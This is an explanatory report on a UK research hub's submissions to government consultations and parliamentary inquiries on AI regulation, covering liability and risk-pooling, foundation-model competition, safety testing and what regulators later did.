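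The hub did not discuss a weakness in the comparison with medicine. Unlike patients, who usually know which pill they took, a rejected job applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved. A Yellow Card for AI would therefore miss many harms unless organisations also had to disclose their use of AI. The government's plans in 2024 relied on a team of specialists to monitor risks and a register of AI risks, neither of which lets the public report harm.

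The hub was most critical of the government's plans for education. It described the assumption that awareness of the new framework would make AI more trustworthy as "overly simplistic". A developer can know all five principles and still treat them as a checklist, so the hub wanted training in ethical judgement. It recommended its own prompts and cards for designers, as well as teaching packs for schools and public events where citizens, regulators and developers could debate AI.

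The hub had some self-interest in this too. It thought universities could do much of the teaching, and twice named Jonathan Ives of Bristol, who co-wrote the response, as someone already working on it. Elsewhere it conceded that even academics are not true outsiders to AI innovation. Its own research also suggested that explanations have limits. In work on robot swarms, performance could get worse when the human operators had different levels of expertise. If that holds elsewhere, giving everyone the same explanation will not be enough.

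### Who pays when AI causes harm

The government asked whether applying its principles through existing law would allocate legal responsibility fairly, and the hub said it would not. Courts in England and Wales decide liability by legal rules, and none of the five principles, including accountability, determines how to divide liability between the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it.

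The hub proposed independent certification to help separate the two roles, and systems that record who was responsible for what at each stage. For high-risk AI where it is still unclear from the evidence who was responsible, it suggested strict liability, compulsory insurance or special compensation funds. Under strict liability, victims need not prove that anyone was careless, but they must still show what caused the harm. Compulsory insurance ensures that whoever is liable can pay. A compensation fund can pay victims even if no one is found liable. The hub cited New Zealand's accident scheme, which covers injuries regardless of fault and in return largely prevents people from suing.

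Companies that receive oil by sea finance the international oil pollution funds, another of the hub's examples, while American taxpayers financed the fund for victims of the 11 September attacks. Copying the oil funds would put the cost on the AI industry. The hub did not choose between these ways of financing a fund or define high-risk AI.

The response's most specific proposal was risk-pooling. Helen Smith, a nurse and ethics researcher who co-wrote the response, had developed the idea with Kit Fotheringham in a 2020 article on AI in clinical decisions. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends too high a dose of a blood thinner, a doctor approves it and the patient has a serious bleed. Smith and Fotheringham argued that the doctor would probably be liable in negligence for letting the error reach the patient. They questioned whether this was fair and thought the software company should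 also owe the patient a duty of care.

With risk-pooling, the clinical side and the company would share responsibility through insurance arranged in advance. The patient would claim on the insurance and receive money quickly, without a dispute over whether the doctor or the software was more to blame.

A pool could make companies less careful if they all paid the same premium, so premiums would have to reflect each company's safety record. The change would also matter less to doctors in NHS hospitals than the argument implies, because a state-run scheme already covers negligence claims against those hospitals. The main gain would be a contribution from the software companies. In February 2024 the government acknowledged that many respondents wanted it to intervene on liability, and promised to seek expert advice on whether the law needed updating. It did not adopt any of the hub's models.

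### The Commons inquiry and the missing bill

The Commons committee ran its own inquiry into AI governance from October 2022 to May 2024. The hub sent written evidence jointly with the Governance and Regulation node and the Functionality node. The committee listed this evidence among 103 submissions in its interim report of August 2023, but did not cite it in the chapters on the challenges of AI and on British policy. On liability, for instance, the committee relied on Cambridge researchers, the Trades Union Congress, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DeepMind.

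None of the witnesses listed in that report spoke for the hub. Dame Wendy Hall gave oral evidence on 22 February 2023, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists her only as a professor at Southampton. Research Professional News reported in *"Auditing" approach for real-time regulation of AI could ensure ethical development* that Hall told MPs Britain needed "sovereign capabilities" in AI. Her argument was for domestic investment and had little to do with the hub's proposals on complaints or liability.

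In its interim report, the committee called on the government to introduce a narrow AI bill in November 2023, which could have created the statutory duty. It warned that otherwise a new law was unlikely before late 2025. The government did not introduce the bill, and said in February 2024 that it would legislate once confident that doing so was right. The committee had also asked for a review of gaps in regulators' powers, and its chair, Greg Clark, welcomed the government's plans for one in *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024). According to Computer Weekly, the committee's final report that May told the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate.

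The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to seek requirements for companies developing the most powerful AI models, whereas the hub had discussed a duty on regulators. There was still no AI bill of either kind in December 2026.

### Responsible AI UK and human rights

Ramchurn is now chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a national research network. In September 2025 the network and a Southampton project on AI for citizens gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Their submission, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2025), has eight authors, of whom only Ramchurn had also signed the hub's response to the white paper. The evidence is a sign of continuity in subject and leadership, but it was not a hub submission.

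Kiden and colleagues made some familiar arguments in response to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. They criticised the plan for giving people no way to appeal against AI-driven decisions, and they wanted regulation to make clear who is responsible when several parties have shaped a system. They also made a newer objection to the plan's emphasis on growth, competitiveness and trust, which "are not proxies for human rights protections". Trust had been the hub's central theme, but people can trust a system even when it violates their rights.

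Kiden and colleagues also discussed a case that the hub had not. In July 2025 the government announced plans to use facial recognition to estimate the age of asylum seekers who say they are under 18. Studies have found that childhood trauma can speed up biological ageing. An algorithm that estimates age from skin and bone structure may therefore misclassify a traumatised child as an adult, and the risk is greatest for the children who have suffered most. Kiden and colleagues asked for caution in using the technology. Given their argument, they could reasonably have asked the government to wait for independent tests on such children.

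On liability, the hub suggested in 2023 that insurance and compensation funds could cover high-risk systems whose failures nobody could trace. Kiden and colleagues instead saw insurance as suitable for minor harm in less critical fields. They argued that in healthcare or aviation, acting without knowing the consequences should count as a breach of duty. They were also more confident that automated reasoning could help trace which action led to the harm.

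They gave the example of a software update that seems to have caused an accident, until a closer look shows that one user's settings triggered the failure. Better tracing would help a court here. But if the accident needed both the update and the settings, each was a cause, and the court would still need a legal rule to decide whether the developer or the user should pay.

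## Evidence on online platforms and large language models

The hub gave evidence on digital platforms two years before it wrote about chatbots. In January 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, published research on how algorithms can harm customers. A platform can use algorithms to charge each shopper a different price or to rank its own products above its rivals'. The CMA asked for evidence and the hub replied. Platforms competing with their own customers were also one of the hub's main worries about AI in 2023.

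In September 2021 Ramchurn and colleagues submitted evidence to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, the government's plan for tackling harmful content online. The bill became law as the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Platforms must now reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from some legal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties. The draft already contained this basic design, so any influence the hub had would have to show in later changes to the wording.

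### The market for foundation models

In May 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority opened a review of foundation models, asking how the market might develop and what principles should guide it. Krook, Anderson and colleagues (2023) replied for the hub on 2 June in *AI Foundation Models*. They thought robust competition was unlikely because only a few international companies could afford the computing power to build the models. They thought a competitive market would probably need some intervention on the cost of training and maintaining models, but did not say what kind. They saw more hope in open-source software, models and data, which smaller organisations could share instead of each paying for its own.

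Large companies already let other businesses build products on their models for a fee, but the hub thought the owner of a model would have too great an advantage in competing with those businesses. For example, if a start-up sells a tool for checking tenancy agreements, each use sends a request to the model's owner, who can see demand growing and launch a rival. The owner also knows how the model works and what data went into it, while the start-up does not. The hub said this had happened on many other digital platforms but did not name any. It wanted a code of conduct introduced quickly rather than remedies after the event, which could come too late to keep a start-up in business.

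The hub also thought the models' answers made it clear that they had absorbed a lot of personal information and copyrighted work. It wanted regulators to be able to inspect the training data and code, even if companies kept some details from the public. Businesses that build on a model would need information too, because a bank, for example, has legal duties that the model's developer may not have considered.

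### One flaw in many products

The hub also worried about "common mode failure", in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a GP surgery, an insurer and a council buy software from three suppliers, who all built it on the same foundation model. After an update, the model reads 03/04 as the American 4 March instead of 3 April. The surgery expects patients a month early, the insurer rejects a claim because it seems to predate the accident, and the council stops a payment a month too soon. All three errors come from the shared model, although the organisations did nothing wrong and each believed it had its own supplier.

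Suppose any model has a 1 per cent chance of such a fault in a given month. If the three suppliers used separate models with unrelated faults, the chance of all three failing in the same month would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With a shared model, it is one in a hundred.

The average number of failures is 0.03 a month with either shared or separate models. Months with any failure are rarer with the shared model, at 1 per cent against almost 3 per cent. One correction to a shared model also repairs every product. The hub's argument is therefore strongest where simultaneous failures do more damage than the same failures spread over time, as they would in hospitals or payment systems, where people need a working alternative.

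### Seven steps

The hub recommended the same seven steps, almost word for word, to the CMA and in *AI regulation*, its response to the white paper:

1. Strengthen the Digital Markets Unit (DMU), the part of the CMA that oversees the most powerful digital firms. With more money and research, it would write rules for different risks, test models before and after release, and look for people misusing them.
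2. Make companies develop models transparently, sharing information about training data, design and possible biases with outside auditors and researchers.
3. Write ethical guidelines specifically for foundation models, covering fairness, privacy, security and the avoidance of harm.
4. Involve researchers, policymakers, industry and the public in writing the rules, for example through advisory boards.
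5. Test models rigorously, for fairness, robustness and environmental impact as well as accuracy.
6. Establish who is accountable for a model and its uses, and give users and affected communities a way to complain.
7. Keep updating models in response to feedback.

The most substantive proposal, on testing, came from researchers at Stanford University, who pointed out that a foundation model is "one step removed from specific tasks". Testing the model itself may give different results from testing a product adapted from it. A company might, for example, make a good medical assistant from a mediocre model by spending heavily on extra training. To compare two such products fairly, a tester has to account for how much data and computing power went into adapting each one.

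The hub gave less evidence for its proposal on updates. It wanted models to evolve with "societal needs and values", which is mostly a question of who gets to decide, but it cited two technical papers on editing what a trained model has learned. Such editing could correct an outdated fact, such as the name of a prime minister, but it would not help a company decide whose feedback to accept when users disagree.

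### Safety documents, audits and computing power

The hub went further in its response to the white paper. It proposed that before releasing a model, a company should have to provide documents showing that the model was "safe enough", including details of its data and performance and an assessment of its impact. The model would also have to pass a set of safety tests. The hub compared this to the work of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but did not suggest what level of safety should be required.

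The submission was also unclear about who would do the checking. It called for companies to conduct "independent audit" of AI systems by building legal requirements into development, and to get support in hiring their own legal experts. It then said that independent auditors should decide whether a model met the safety thresholds. Companies should check their own work, but only outside auditors would be independent.

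The government asked whether measuring computing power could help it govern foundation models. The hub strongly agreed, saying that it would reveal how much energy models need and which companies can afford to compete. It also listed practical problems, such as the lack of standard measures and the variety of hardware. Much of this came from an OECD blueprint for national computing capacity. A regulator can't use a country's computing power to decide which models to inspect, but it could use the amount that went into training each model to identify the largest ones before anyone has tested them. If it relied on this alone, it would miss a small model with a dangerous ability.

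### Problems with the hub's case

Five of the six people who wrote the CMA response also signed the white paper response, so different authorship can't explain much of the tension between the two.

The CMA response also contains a tension. Krook and colleagues doubted that any national body could control the primary market, the one for foundation models themselves, and suggested concentrating on the tools and data that businesses use to adapt models. Yet they asked the DMU, a national body, to govern foundation models and demand transparency in how companies develop them. One could reconcile these positions by saying that Britain cannot decide how many companies build models in California but can set conditions for selling them to British customers. Even so, a competition unit is an odd choice for policing privacy, bias and misuse, because its expertise is in market power and a company with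 no market power could release a dangerous model.

The hub also told the CMA, without offering evidence, that companies were using the "rhetoric of existential threat" to lobby for rules that would keep out smaller competitors. In its white paper response, it urged the government to listen to Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google and feared that competition was pushing companies to release models too quickly. These views are compatible, since companies can exploit a real danger, and Hinton no longer had an employer's interests to defend.

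The bigger conflict is that the hub's proposed rules could protect the companies it accused of lobbying for protection. Much of the cost of safety documents, audits and legal teams is fixed, so it would be a far greater burden for a company with 20 employees than for one with 20,000. An exemption for small, low-risk models would have reduced the problem, but the hub did not propose one.

The hub's evidence on bias is weaker still. Both responses rely on Snorkel AI, a company that sells software for preparing training data. The hub repeated the company's claim that its product was for "correcting biases in AI systematically" and cited no independent test of it. Yet in its white paper response, the hub also used the Rotterdam welfare algorithm to argue that a supplier's good intentions are no substitute for outside testing.

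The hub also misunderstood weak supervision, which it described as a risk of training models on unlabelled data. In Snorkel's research, weak supervision is a method of labelling data. Developers write rough rules that label examples automatically, instead of marking thousands by hand, and software weighs the rules against each other when they disagree. The hub quoted the company's ambition to make weak supervision "accessible and performant", which is inconsistent with describing it as a risk.

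### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models in July 2023. The hub submitted its evidence, *AI large language models inquiry* (Krook, Williams and colleagues, 2023), on 29 August. Two of the seven authors, Krook and Ramchurn, had also written the response to the CMA.

At the first hearing, on 12 September, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said that earlier public investments in AI had received little attention. One of his examples, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*, was £30 million for the hub, though that is roughly the budget of the whole TAS programme, not the hub's own.

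The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, lists the hub as a witness but does not cite its evidence in any chapter. The committee had 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence to draw on. Dame Wendy Hall was among the witnesses but did not represent the hub.

The peers nevertheless shared several of the concerns the hub had raised in June. They were less sure than the hub that competition would fail, but they thought a few large models might power many smaller ones. They cited an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation, that developing a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models, said that past inaction had left "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing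 providers". The committee asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy and, like the hub, warned of single points of failure.

Zoë Webster of BT, the telecoms company, illustrated the hub's point about businesses that build on other companies' models. She told the committee she worried that BT would be answerable for a model's faults without knowing what data had gone into it or how it had been tested. The committee recommended that developers publish key information about their models in a consistent form.

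The Lords committee gave a fuller account of lobbying than the hub did. It described a risk of "regulatory capture", in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. This can happen without lobbying if officials lack technical knowledge and depend on the few companies that have it. The committee's suggestions included training officials and measuring how new rules affect competition. It also recognised that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them, whereas the hub had criticised only the dominant companies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned the committee against a "government-protected cartel", but it invests in AI start-ups and so had its own reasons to prefer light regulation.

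The clearest difference was over risk. The committee thought AI was almost certain not to threaten human existence within three years and highly likely not to within ten, and that such fears should not distract the government from more immediate problems. It took smaller catastrophes more seriously. It thought an AI disaster that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not rule one out.

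The committee therefore wanted compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with powers to suspend a release or recall a model. This was more selective than the hub's demand for safety documents from companies in general. The peers also insisted that the tests should not create undue barriers for open models. They thought capabilities would probably be a better basis than computing power for choosing which models to test, though harder to measure. The hub's comparison with medicines also looked premature. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that AI did not yet have tests equivalent to even the first stage of a drug trial.

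The peers gave the job of designing the tests to the AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, rather than to the DMU. Their survey of regulators suggests that the hub's plan would have been difficult, because the whole CMA had nine data scientists and three data engineers, supported by 20 technologists, and no specialists in AI governance.

### What the CMA and the government did

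The CMA's first report on foundation models, published in September 2023, proposed seven principles: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Access meant that developers should be able to get the data and computing power they need, and fair dealing meant that powerful companies should not unfairly favour their own products. The principles had no legal force. They match much of what the hub had said about the market, but they are too general to trace to one respondent.

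The DMU gained its powers from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and could use them from January 2025. The CMA can now give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if its market power there is substantial and entrenched. It can then set rules for the company's conduct and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These rules resemble the code of conduct the hub wanted, but the government introduced the bill in April 2023, more than a month before the hub's response. The Act is also much narrower than the hub's wider plan, because it does not let the DMU demand safety tests from every developer.

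In October 2025 the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search, and gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms. The search decision covered the AI summaries that Google shows with its results, but not its Gemini chatbot. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their work out of those summaries. The proposal addresses one of the hub's concerns, that a company would use its dominance in an older market to gain an advantage in AI. But the CMA based it on Google's power in search, whereas the hub had wanted the DMU to regulate the models directly.

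UK Parliament's *Large language models* records that the Conservative government replied to the Lords committee on 2 May 2024. Lord Vallance, the science minister, responded for the Labour government when peers debated the report that November. Neither government made the safety tests compulsory. In December 2026, British law still did not generally require a company to show that a foundation model was safe before releasing it.
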